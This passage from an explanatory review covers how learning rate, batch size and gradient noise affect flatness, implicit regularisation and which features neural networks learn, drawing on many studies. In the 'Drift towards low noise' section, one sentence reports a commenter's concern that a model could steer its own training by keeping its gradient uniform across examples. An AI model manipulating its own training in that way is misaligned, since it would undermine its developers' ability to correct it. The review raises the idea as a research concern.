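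- They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary test images. On sketches and other unusual images, the sharper versions consistently did better.
- Fifty copies of the language model BERT differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. On one set of unusual sentences their errors ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

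These models had not all fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), sharpness predicted test error well. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

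Adaptive sharpness did fall as the learning rate rose, so higher rates gave flatter networks. This could explain why the correlation between sharpness and test error changes sign. A high learning rate often helps when researchers train a ResNet from scratch, so the flatter networks have lower test error. But when they fine-tune CLIP, a high learning rate damages features that the model learned from a much larger data set, so the flatter networks do worse on unusual images.

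The right measure of flatness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights depends on the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while the worst-case rise depends on the size of the largest coefficient. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, whereas (½, ½, ½, ½) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½, so the first model is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. Which model generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves few inputs or many.

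Later work has not settled the matter. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure of sharpness that correlates strongly with generalisation. Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, finds that common methods for improving generalisation, such as weight decay and data augmentation, often lead to sharper minima that can generalise better.

### More data, sharper solutions

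Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found both positive and negative correlations between flatness and generalisation in the same kind of network. They moved each trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. They then estimated the volume of the low-loss region as proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance and n the number of weights. Counting only the points they could reach in a straight line from the trained weights avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues described. Small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. Their main MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a region 1 per cent wider in every direction has about 10¹⁰¹⁶ times the volume.

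With the training set fixed, smaller batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. The optimiser was AdamW at its default settings, so a smaller batch also meant a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size.

The pattern reversed when Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data. A network trained on 60 MNIST digits reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 per cent. Both fit the 60 digits, but when both volumes were measured using the loss on those digits alone, the network trained on all 60,000 had the smaller volume. The 60-digit loss therefore had a sharper minimum that generalised better than the one found by training on those digits alone.

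One hypothesis is that training tends to find the largest regions of low training loss, and that adding data changes which regions are largest. Adding examples shrinks almost every region, but those whose solutions misclassify the new examples shrink fastest or disappear. The region around a sharp solution that generalises well can then become the largest one left.

When the extra examples had wrong labels, the solutions had even smaller volumes and generalised badly, so sharpness isn't desirable in itself. Most sharp solutions probably generalise poorly, and a few generalise better than any flat one. Flatness may therefore help to compare networks trained with two batch sizes on the same data, even if it doesn't explain why either generalises as well as it does.

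### Changing flatness directly

To test whether flatness causes good generalisation, researchers have to change it and see whether test error changes too. Kaur and colleagues did this with an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training every run to 99 per cent training accuracy. At a batch size of 100, raising the learning rate lowered sharpness and improved test accuracy. At 5,000, raising the learning rate still lowered sharpness, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. Some small-batch runs had much better test accuracy than large-batch runs with similar sharpness.

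One experiment multiplied the learning rate η and the batch size B by the same factor, for example from η = 0.005 and B = 100 to η = 0.025 and B = 500. Sharpness fell, as the stability limit predicts, but test accuracy stayed about the same. In this experiment, test accuracy followed η/B, while sharpness also depended on η itself.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a more direct intervention. At each step it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss is also low at all nearby weights. SAM improves test accuracy on many tasks, which is often cited as evidence that flatness causes generalisation. But Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowered sharpness at both a small and a large batch size, and improved accuracy only at the small one. At the large batch size, stronger SAM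 slightly reduced accuracy. *SAM operates far from home* (2023) reports that SAM's effect grows as batches shrink, and that the Hessian alone then no longer determines how training proceeds. SAM's benefit may therefore come partly from something other than lower curvature.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) provide the clearest case in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian and compare four kinds of two-layer ReLU network, each trained with SAM on 100 examples.

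| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a hidden unit's input. It lets the network dedicate one hidden unit to each training example, with that unit outputting zero for every other input. Such a network fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero for everything it hasn't seen. Another network solves the task properly with four hidden units. By the formulas of Wen and colleagues, both networks have a trace of 4√31, or about 22.3, the lowest possible for a perfect fit. So flatness can't distinguish memorising from learning the rule here. In practice, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but they generalised much worse.

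With layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs together, memorising solutions are again among the flattest. SAM still found solutions that generalised almost perfectly, so something besides flatness must explain why it found them.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and language models to avoid flat solutions. These models took much longer to generalise. They conclude that flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation, provided that the learned features represent the data well. They used relative flatness, which scales the curvature of the loss in the last layer by the size of that layer's weights, and estimated it with an upper bound.

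*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows a problem with that bound. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights can make the bound arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Training against the bound can therefore push two classifiers that make identical predictions towards different functions. In Opazo's long runs on CIFAR-10, this training suppressed generalisation, and the effect was reversible. The evidence that it delays generalisation after a network has memorised its data was less consistent. Training against the bound clearly affects generalisation, but we can't attribute the whole effect to flatness.

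The two 2025 studies also disagree about grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and found that its solution became flatter, by their measure, just as it began to generalise. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the same kind of task and measured flatness by the volume around the solution, which shrank steadily as the network went from memorising to generalising. The studies used different networks and different measures, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the disagreement.

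## How can noise and large steps favour simpler functions?

Flatness is at best an indirect guide to what a network has learned, so theorists have looked for ways that learning rate and batch size could affect the learned function directly, for example by making the network rely on fewer inputs or hidden units. They have proved several such effects, mostly in small linear networks, where they can calculate the outcome of training.

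### The penalty hidden in a finite step

The smooth path of gradient flow bends continuously as the slope changes. A step of GD goes straight for its whole length. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by approximately

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

where H is the Hessian, while one step of GD moves them by −η∇L. The difference is −½η²H∇L, and H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|². GD therefore follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

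L + (η/4)|∇L|²

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derive this formula and name the effect after the extra term, which penalises steep places.

In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², |∇L|² equals 2L(u² + v²). The penalty is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't rank them, but it bends the path towards minima where u² + v², and so the sharpness, is low. We can also follow this effect exactly. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, whereas each step of GD multiplies it by

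1 − η²r²

where r = uv − 1 is the current error. From the starting point (2, 0), gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 4.47, GD with η = 0.1 at 4.42, and GD with η = 0.4 at 3.65. The stability limit does not explain the last result, because at η = 0.4 the limit is 5 and the minimum reached by gradient flow would be stable too.

Barrett and Dherin point out that this penalty can't help GD escape a local minimum, since every local minimum of the loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss.

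Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to batches. SGD computes each batch's gradient at weights that the earlier batches have already moved, so the result of an epoch depends on the order of the batches. Averaged over all orders, and for batches much smaller than the data set, the modified loss is

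L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr S

where tr S is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The new term penalises places where the examples' gradients disagree. Its strength depends on η/B, so it gives the linear scaling rule without any appeal to a temperature.

To test this, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32. A learning rate of 1/64 gave the best test accuracy, although a rate 16 times lower gave the best training accuracy. They then trained at a low rate of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss, with an adjustable coefficient in place of η. The best coefficient was also 1/64. With this penalty in the loss, the same learning rate, 1/256, gave the best training and test accuracy. The explicit penalty seems to provide much of the benefit of a large learning rate.

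Smith and colleagues tested the penalty account against the temperature account by taking n steps of size η/n on each batch before drawing the next one. To first order, this adds the same noise as one step of size η, so the temperature is unchanged, but the penalty is n times weaker. With the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at n = 1 to 88.8 per cent at n = 16, even though the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates. Temperature alone can't explain this drop. The weaker penalty might, but the two procedures also differ in how large a step they can take before training becomes unstable, and the modified loss doesn't describe training near that limit.

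The derivation also assumes that ηN/B, the learning rate times the number of batches in an epoch, is small. With 50,000 images and the best settings in the first experiment, this product is about 24. The formula is only the first term of a series, so the later terms may matter at this value.

### Noisy labels

With squared error, both penalties vanish once the network fits every example, so they can influence only the route to a solution. Errors in the labels can keep the noise from vanishing. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) studies SGD that adds a new error of +σ or −σ to each label at every step.

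At a perfect fit, the covariance of the resulting gradient noise is exactly σ²H/B. Apart from the factor σ², this is what Jastrzębski and colleagues assumed, so for small steps the noise raises the average loss by σ² times the amount they calculated:

(ησ²/4B) tr H

The weights can reduce this term by moving along the surface of perfect fits to points where the trace of the Hessian is smaller. The term equals the variance penalty of Smith and colleagues with every example's squared error fixed at σ².

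For larger steps, the penalty on a curvature h is λ(h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …), where λ = ησ²/B. With η = 0.1, for example, the stability limit is 20, and the penalty on a curvature of 19 is about three times the first term alone. Raising η and B by the same factor leaves λ unchanged but penalises the largest curvatures more heavily.

Damian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SGD started near a perfect fit comes close to a point where the loss plus this penalty is approximately stationary. This point need not be the flattest one. The theorem also requires a learning rate safely below the stability limit.

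Movement along the surface of perfect fits can be slow. In the two-weight network, the error at each step is now about σ, so u² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²σ²/B per step on average. With η = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and a batch size of 1, this difference halves roughly every 7,000 steps. With a batch size of 4, it halves roughly every 28,000.

### Choosing between inputs

We need a network with several inputs to see the function itself change. A diagonal linear network computes the sum of βⱼxⱼ over its inputs xⱼ, where each coefficient βⱼ is the product of two weights, uⱼ and vⱼ. It can express only linear functions, but using products of weights as coefficients changes how it learns.

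*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) uses a problem with three inputs and two training examples, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with a target of 3.1. The network can fit them with a coefficient of 3.1 on the third input alone, with coefficients of about 2.19 on each of the first two, or with a mixture of these solutions. The solutions are different functions, since for the new input (0, 0, 1) the first predicts 3.1 and the second predicts 0. The first is also sparser, meaning it has fewer nonzero coefficients.

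Which solution gradient flow reaches depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose every vⱼ starts at 0 and every uⱼ at √2α. The speed at which a coefficient responds to its gradient is

uⱼ² + vⱼ² = 2√(α⁴ + βⱼ²)

When α is small, a coefficient that has begun to grow moves much faster than one near zero, so a few inputs take over. When α is large, all the coefficients move at about the same speed. Earlier work by Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of

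Σ [βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) − √(βⱼ² + α⁴)]

For small α this is nearly proportional to the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which favours sparse solutions, and for large α to the sum of their squares, which favours spreading the work over many inputs. In the three-input example, minimising it gives these results:

| Starting size α | Coefficient of third input | Coefficient of each other input |
|---|---|---|
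| very large | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 2.93 | 0.12 |

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that noise acts like a smaller starting size. With L as half the mean squared error and a batch size of 1, SGD reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from

α_final = α exp(−η mⱼ ∫L dt)

where mⱼ is the average square of input j and the integral runs over the whole of training. The reason is the same shrinkage as before. Each step multiplies uⱼ² − vⱼ² by 1 − η²gⱼ², where gⱼ is the batch's gradient for coefficient j, and noise raises the average of gⱼ². In the three-input example every mⱼ is 1, so α falls tenfold if η times the integral is 2.3.

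A run whose loss falls slowly therefore ends at a sparser solution. In a test with 40 examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered, SGD reached a lower test loss than GD across a range of starting weight sizes, α. The proof models SGD as a differential equation with simplified noise, and its result holds with high probability for small learning rates. When α is very large, Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and GD to reach the same solution.

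Large steps shrink uⱼ² − vⱼ² in GD too, but unevenly. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Even and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can make GD's solutions less sparse. Suppose both predictions in the three-input example are off by the same amount r. The full gradient is r for the third coefficient and 0.71r for each of the others, so the third input's effective starting size shrinks about twice as fast as theirs on a logarithmic scale. A smaller starting size increases the penalty on a large coefficient in the formula above, so GD then favours the other two inputs. With a batch size of 1, the average squared gradient is r² for all three, so their starting sizes shrink together and the sparse solution keeps its advantage.

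Sanyal and colleagues identify another effect of large steps, which they call Drift. It grows roughly with the cube of the gradient, so it builds up while gradients keep the same sign and cancels when they alternate. In the example, Drift can offset the uneven shrinkage. GD ended closer to the sparse solution with η = 0.3, but with η = 0.4 it oscillated at the edge of stability and relied more on the first two inputs.

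The stability limit leads to the same prediction. The sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2 and the two-input solution at least 4.4, while the limit is 6.7 at η = 0.3 and 5 at η = 0.4. So the higher learning rate rules out only the sparse solution. But label noise would favour the sparse solution, because its smallest possible trace is 6.2, against 8.8 for the two-input solution. Its trace can be lower because all its curvature lies in one direction.

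Noise doesn't always restore sparsity at high learning rates. In a larger problem with 48 examples and 768 inputs, four of them relevant, Sanyal and colleagues found that neither GD nor SGD with a batch size of 12 recovered the true coefficients well at η = 0.35. A modified GD that rebalances the shrinkage did much better.

### Drift towards low noise

*SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021) argues that SGD drifts from noisy regions to quiet ones simply because the strength of gradient noise varies from place to place. The post compares the weights to a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water. The grain moves quickly in the hot part and slowly in the cold part, so it spends more time in the cold part. For SGD, this drift is −½(η/B)∇·S, where ∇·S measures how the noise covariance S changes across weight space.

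Steven Byrnes objected that particles don't always gather where they diffuse slowly. Air moves slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at a constant temperature it is no denser there than elsewhere in the room. johnswentworth replied with a random walk in which the rate of leaving each place depends only on that place. Such a walk spends more time in the places it leaves slowly. The rocks differ because they slow molecules entering the gaps as much as those leaving. Byrnes accepted this. SGD resembles the random walk because it computes each noisy gradient at its current weights, before it moves.

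The drift describes where a run is likely to be, which can differ from the average over many runs. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average over many runs stays constant, but one rise and one fall together leave 75 per cent of the original weight. Almost every run therefore shrinks towards zero, while a few very large values keep the average constant.

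The post offers no evidence about what kind of network has low gradient noise, although its author suspects that modular networks do. A commenter, adamShimi, raised the concern that if a model could influence its own training by making its gradient nearly the same on every example, this drift might reinforce that behaviour.

### Neurons that vanish or merge

We know that the noise is low at some settings of the weights. If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, its gradient is zero on every example (for common activation functions), so no batch can change those weights. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Near either arrangement, the noise that could move the weights away from it is weak.

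Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, work out when SGD falls into such arrangements. Let w be the distance from one of them, h the curvature of the loss there, and cw the size of the single-example noise at distance w. Then

dw = −hw dt + √(η/B) cw dW

As in the multiplication example, the typical size of w changes at a different rate from its average. The logarithm of w falls at an average rate of

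h + (η/2B)c²

and w collapses to zero if this is positive. The curvature h may be negative, which means that the network could lower its loss by moving away. Enough noise can still hold it in place. Noise can therefore simplify a network at the expense of its training loss, something that a choice between perfect fits never requires.

Chen and colleagues apply the condition to a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy outputs of another network. The data contain several patterns of different strengths, and the weakest consist mostly of noise. The network doesn't learn patterns weaker than ηc²/2, where c² now stands for the strength of the gradient noise. Lowering the learning rate later allows it to learn some of them, but this takes longer the closer their weights have come to zero. By the end of training the network has mainly learned the strong patterns, which lowers its test error.

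They looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers, large groups of neurons had almost identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for longer before dropping it to 0.01 also left fewer and raised the final test accuracy, even though the training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving long before the drop. But changes in batch size had complicated effects on the number of independent neurons. In the theory, only η/B matters, so either the theory omits something important about these networks or noise isn't the main reason the learning rate had an effect.

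### Balance between layers

Rescaling a network's layers, as Dinh and colleagues did, gives a continuous range of weights with the same outputs. Gradient flow has no preference within this range, and where it ends depends on where it started. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that noise does have a preference. If u and v are the weights of two neighbouring layers that can be rescaled in this way, then without weight decay

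d(|u|² − |v|²)/dt = (η/B)(tr S_u − tr S_v)

where S_u and S_v are the noise covariances of the two layers. Making u larger and v smaller reduces the noise in u and increases the noise in v. The weights therefore drift towards a single point where the noise in the two layers balances. They prove that this point exists and, except in special cases, is unique, so SGD can forget its starting balance while gradient flow can't. The time needed to reach it is proportional to B/η.

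This balance point may be flatter or sharper than the starting point, depending on the data. Moving along the symmetry doesn't change the function, so it can't by itself make the function simpler, but it can change the network's hidden activity. Ziyin and colleagues trained two-layer networks to reproduce 40 inputs, with extra noise in one of the target outputs. Under SGD, the hidden activity matched the prediction for a linear network even though the network was non-linear, but under GD it was quite different.

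### Evidence from larger networks

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues tested the link between large steps and sparsity in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2023). According to Chen and colleagues, the paper's main observation is that long training at a large learning rate keeps the loss high, and that the bias towards sparsity is stronger while the loss is high. This finding agrees with the formula of Pesme and colleagues, in which the starting size shrinks for as long as the loss stays high.

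The local learning coefficient is a more general measure of simplicity. As ε becomes small, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of a minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so halving ε reduces the volume by only 16 per cent. A lower coefficient means that the weights can change in more ways with little effect on the loss, so the solution takes fewer bits to specify.

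Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave the coefficient unchanged. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to make a minimum arbitrarily sharp therefore doesn't affect it. Rescaling may still change estimates of the coefficient, because the method measures the average rise in loss over weights sampled near the solution, and what counts as near depends on the scale of the weights.

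They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings. With a higher learning rate, a smaller batch size or more momentum, the estimated coefficient fell and test accuracy rose, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. This is good evidence that the settings affect which solution training reaches at equal loss. The result fits every mechanism that depends on η/B, so it doesn't show which one is responsible. The coefficient describes the loss around the weights, and two networks with the same coefficient may still compute different functions.

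### When noise changes only the speed

A recent result seems to contradict much of this. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) study linear networks of any depth that start with small weights and learn to imitate a fixed linear function. GD learns the patterns in this function one after another, strongest first, with long plateaus in the loss between them. They find that SGD learns the same patterns in the same order, but more slowly.

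Their formula for the noise suggests why. Let s be the strength of a pattern and w the strength the network has learned so far. In a two-layer network without label noise, the variance that SGD adds to w per unit of time is

8(η/B)(s − w)²w²

This is zero before learning begins and again once w equals s. In between, it is proportional to the square of what the network still has to learn, so weak patterns receive little noise. Chen and colleagues assumed noise of the same strength for every pattern, which is why weak patterns could collapse in their model. Corlouer and colleagues predict that if the labels are noisy, w fluctuates around a value close to s, with a variance proportional to η/B.

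The formula assumes that the layers stay balanced and that the patterns don't interfere with one another, but experiments showed the same order of learning when these conditions held only roughly. The analysis also uses a continuous model of SGD, so it doesn't capture the effects of large steps.

The two lines of work differ most in their data. Corlouer and colleagues draw fresh examples for every batch, with inputs that vary in all directions, so only one linear function has the lowest possible loss, and noise can't change which function the network finally learns. Pesme and colleagues have fewer examples than input dimensions, so many functions fit the data perfectly, and noise helps determine which one the network learns.

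## Do learning rate and batch size change which features an image classifier uses?

A colour detector and a shape detector can fit the same training images equally well. The proofs in the previous section suggest that learning rate and batch size could favour one over the other, but most of those proofs cover only linear networks. To test this on image classifiers, researchers build images in which two features each predict the label, train classifiers on them at different learning rates and batch sizes, and test on images where one feature is missing or the two features predict different labels.

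### Which pattern comes first

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns, and that this order affects the final function. They compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. The network with the lower initial rate performed better on both training and validation images for 60 epochs. Then both schedules lowered the rate, and the network with the higher initial rate overtook it.

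They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network trained on examples that contain one or both of two patterns. The first pattern is easy to fit, because a flat boundary separates the classes, but it is so noisy that the network needs many examples to place the boundary well. The second pattern is harder to fit, because one class lies between two halves of the other, but it varies so little that a network can memorise it from a few examples. In the simplest version, 20 per cent of the examples contain only the first pattern, 20 per cent only the second, and 60 per cent both.

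At a small learning rate, the network soon memorises the second pattern. It then classifies the examples with both patterns correctly, so their gradients almost vanish, leaving only 20 per cent of the data from which to learn the first pattern. At a large learning rate, noise keeps changing which hidden units respond to an input. This prevents the network from memorising the second pattern, which requires a precise arrangement of those units, until the rate drops. Meanwhile, it learns the first pattern from 80 per cent of the data. It ends with a lower test error than the network trained at a small rate, even though the theorem allows the small-rate run to reach an equal or lower training loss.

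In this proof, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the full gradient, so the effect of the noise depends on η alone. If the noise came from sampling batches instead, its effect would depend on η/B.

To reproduce the effect on real images, Li and colleagues added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 photographs and made the patch depend on the label. In each epoch, 20 per cent of the images had no patch, 16 per cent showed only a patch, and 64 per cent showed both the photograph and the patch. They trained each network for 60 epochs, then tested it on photographs without patches.

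| Training | Accuracy without patches |
|---|---|
| Rate of 0.1, then 0.004 from epoch 30 | 87.6% |
| Rate of 0.004 throughout | 69.9% |
| Rate of 0.004, with noise added to hidden units at first | 81.4% |

In separate runs on ordinary photographs, the small learning rate gave 65 per cent accuracy with 10,000 images and 83 per cent with all 50,000. The small-rate network in the patch experiment therefore seems to have learned about objects mostly from the 10,000 photographs that never had a patch. Adding noise closed about two thirds of the gap, which suggests that noise, rather than step size itself, causes much of the effect. But this noise was added to the hidden units and did not come from batches. The runs were also matched by number of epochs, not by training loss.

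### How large the rate should be

In this account, a large learning rate at first favours patterns that are easy to fit. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*. They trained networks at a fixed initial rate, then continued at a rate low enough for the networks to converge, so any lasting difference between runs came from the first phase. They also fixed the length of the weight vector to keep the effective learning rate constant.

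In one task, each input contained 16 features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. Networks that started at a low learning rate used all 16 about equally but none reliably. Networks that started just above the highest rate at which training converges relied much more on a few features and had the best test accuracy. This preference persisted through the second phase. Networks that started at still higher rates lost this preference and were less accurate.

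For CIFAR-10, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used bands of spatial frequency as stand-ins for features and filtered the test images so that each contained a single band. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of colour and high frequencies to fine detail. Networks that started at a low learning rate did about equally well on every band, with a slight preference for background colour and low frequencies. Those that started at the best rates did much better on middle frequencies than on the others, and an ordinary ResNet-18 with momentum and data augmentation showed the same pattern. Background colour is presumably easier to fit than middle-frequency patterns, so they suggest that a large learning rate favours useful features even when those features are complex.

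The two findings may be compatible. Noise easily disrupts the hard pattern that Li and colleagues studied, but it may not disrupt middle frequencies as easily. Sadrtdinov and colleagues did not compare batch sizes, so their results could come from either η or η/B. They also warn that the features their best networks relied on happened to be useful, and that the favoured features might be spurious in other data.

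### Core and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They used data sets in which a core feature predicts the label in both training and testing, while a simpler, spurious feature predicts it only in training. In Colored MNIST, the core feature is a digit's shape and the spurious feature is its colour. In Double MNIST, each image shows two digits, and the brighter one is the spurious feature. In MNIST-CIFAR, each image combines a digit with a photograph, and the photograph is the core feature.

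In the first two data sets, 2.5 per cent of the training images are conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. In the third, the share is usually 10 per cent. The core feature therefore predicts the training labels better than the spurious one does, unlike in the toy case of coloured shapes. But a network trained on Colored MNIST can still reach perfect training accuracy by using colour for most digits and memorising the roughly 1,500 exceptions.

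Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at a range of constant learning rates until each network classified every training image correctly. They measured accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label. They also measured prunability, the fraction of this accuracy that remains after some of the neurons are removed, averaged over nine pruning levels between 10 and 90 per cent. The table gives the lowest and highest values of each measure across learning rates. Both generally rose with the learning rate.

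| Data and network | Test accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 0.94–0.97 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 0.28–0.49 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 35.2–35.4% | 0.93–0.94 |

These differences are very large for networks with the same training accuracy. But the effect depends on the network. On MNIST-CIFAR, the learning rate made almost no difference to the fully connected network, which trained on data with 25 per cent conflicting examples.

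Networks with equal training accuracy can still have different losses, so Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST until the loss fell below 0.00001. Test accuracy barely changed, so neither the difference in loss nor too little training explains the result. Dividing the learning rate by ten after 1,000 steps did not remove the effect either. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.001 gained nearly the full benefit of the high rate within 1,000 steps, or two epochs. The high rate therefore seems to act early, as the freezing account of Yang and colleagues would predict.

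Accuracy shows only indirectly which feature a network uses. For a more direct measure, they computed how selectively each neuron in the last hidden layer responds to one class:

selectivity = p × (a − b)/(a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred class, b is its average activity for the other classes, and p is the share of images in the preferred class that activate it. A neuron with a = 3, b = 1 and p = 0.8 has a selectivity of 0.4. On test images where colour is uninformative, high selectivity means that the neuron responds to digit shape. In the ResNet-18 networks trained on Colored MNIST, average selectivity rose from 0.38 to 0.63 as the learning rate increased. In Double MNIST, where the two digits occupy different pixels, the selectivity measure agreed with an estimate of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

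The evidence from natural images is weaker. A vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. Its accuracy on the group of faces where it did worst ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent across learning rates. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at higher learning rates gave less weight to background pixels. This could mean that they relied less on spurious features, but a background can also be informative, and the data sets do not label which features are spurious.

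### Is it the step size or the noise?

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18, one at a time. This table again gives the lowest and highest test accuracy.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size, from 100 to 3 | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum, from 0.1 to 0.99 | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
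| Strength of adaptive SAM | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |

Reducing the batch size worked almost as well as raising the learning rate, so robustness to the spurious feature may depend mostly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. Momentum fits this pattern because it raises the effective learning rate. Adaptive SAM favours flat solutions directly but helped much less on MNIST-CIFAR. This suggests that flatness alone does not explain the benefit there.

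The other measures depend more on the learning rate itself. On Double MNIST, prunability reached 0.80 when the researchers varied the learning rate but only 0.51 when they varied the batch size. The highest average selectivity was 0.63 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. But the experiment can't fully separate the effect of η from that of η/B, because they never raised the learning rate and batch size together. Raising both by the same factor would show whether a network's features change when its temperature stays the same.

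*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* supports a role for noise. In its experiments, full-batch gradient descent with large steps also hovered at a constant loss, but its features did not become as sparse as those of SGD, and its test loss did not improve. However, sparse activity may be a by-product of large learning rates, because Barsbey and colleagues found that some rates were high enough to improve test accuracy and prunability but too low to make hidden activity sparser.

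### Confident errors

Barsbey and colleagues propose that a high learning rate favours the core feature because it increases the loss from the network's early mistakes. Networks tend to learn the simpler, spurious feature first, so for a while they classify most examples correctly but misclassify those in which the spurious and core features conflict. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the network more confident in both its right and its wrong answers. Cross-entropy loss is almost zero for a confident right answer but large for a confident wrong one.

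Suppose a two-class network relies entirely on the spurious feature, and 25 of 1,000 examples conflict with it. If the predicted class scores 1 higher than the other, each correct example has a loss of 0.31 and each conflicting example a loss of 1.31, so the conflicting examples contribute 10 per cent of the total loss. If the difference is 6, the losses are 0.0025 and 6.0, and the conflicting examples contribute 98 per cent. Training then proceeds almost as if the data set contained only conflicting examples, and large updates disrupt the parts of the network that detect the spurious feature. At a low learning rate, the network can instead memorise the conflicting examples while its confidence is still modest.

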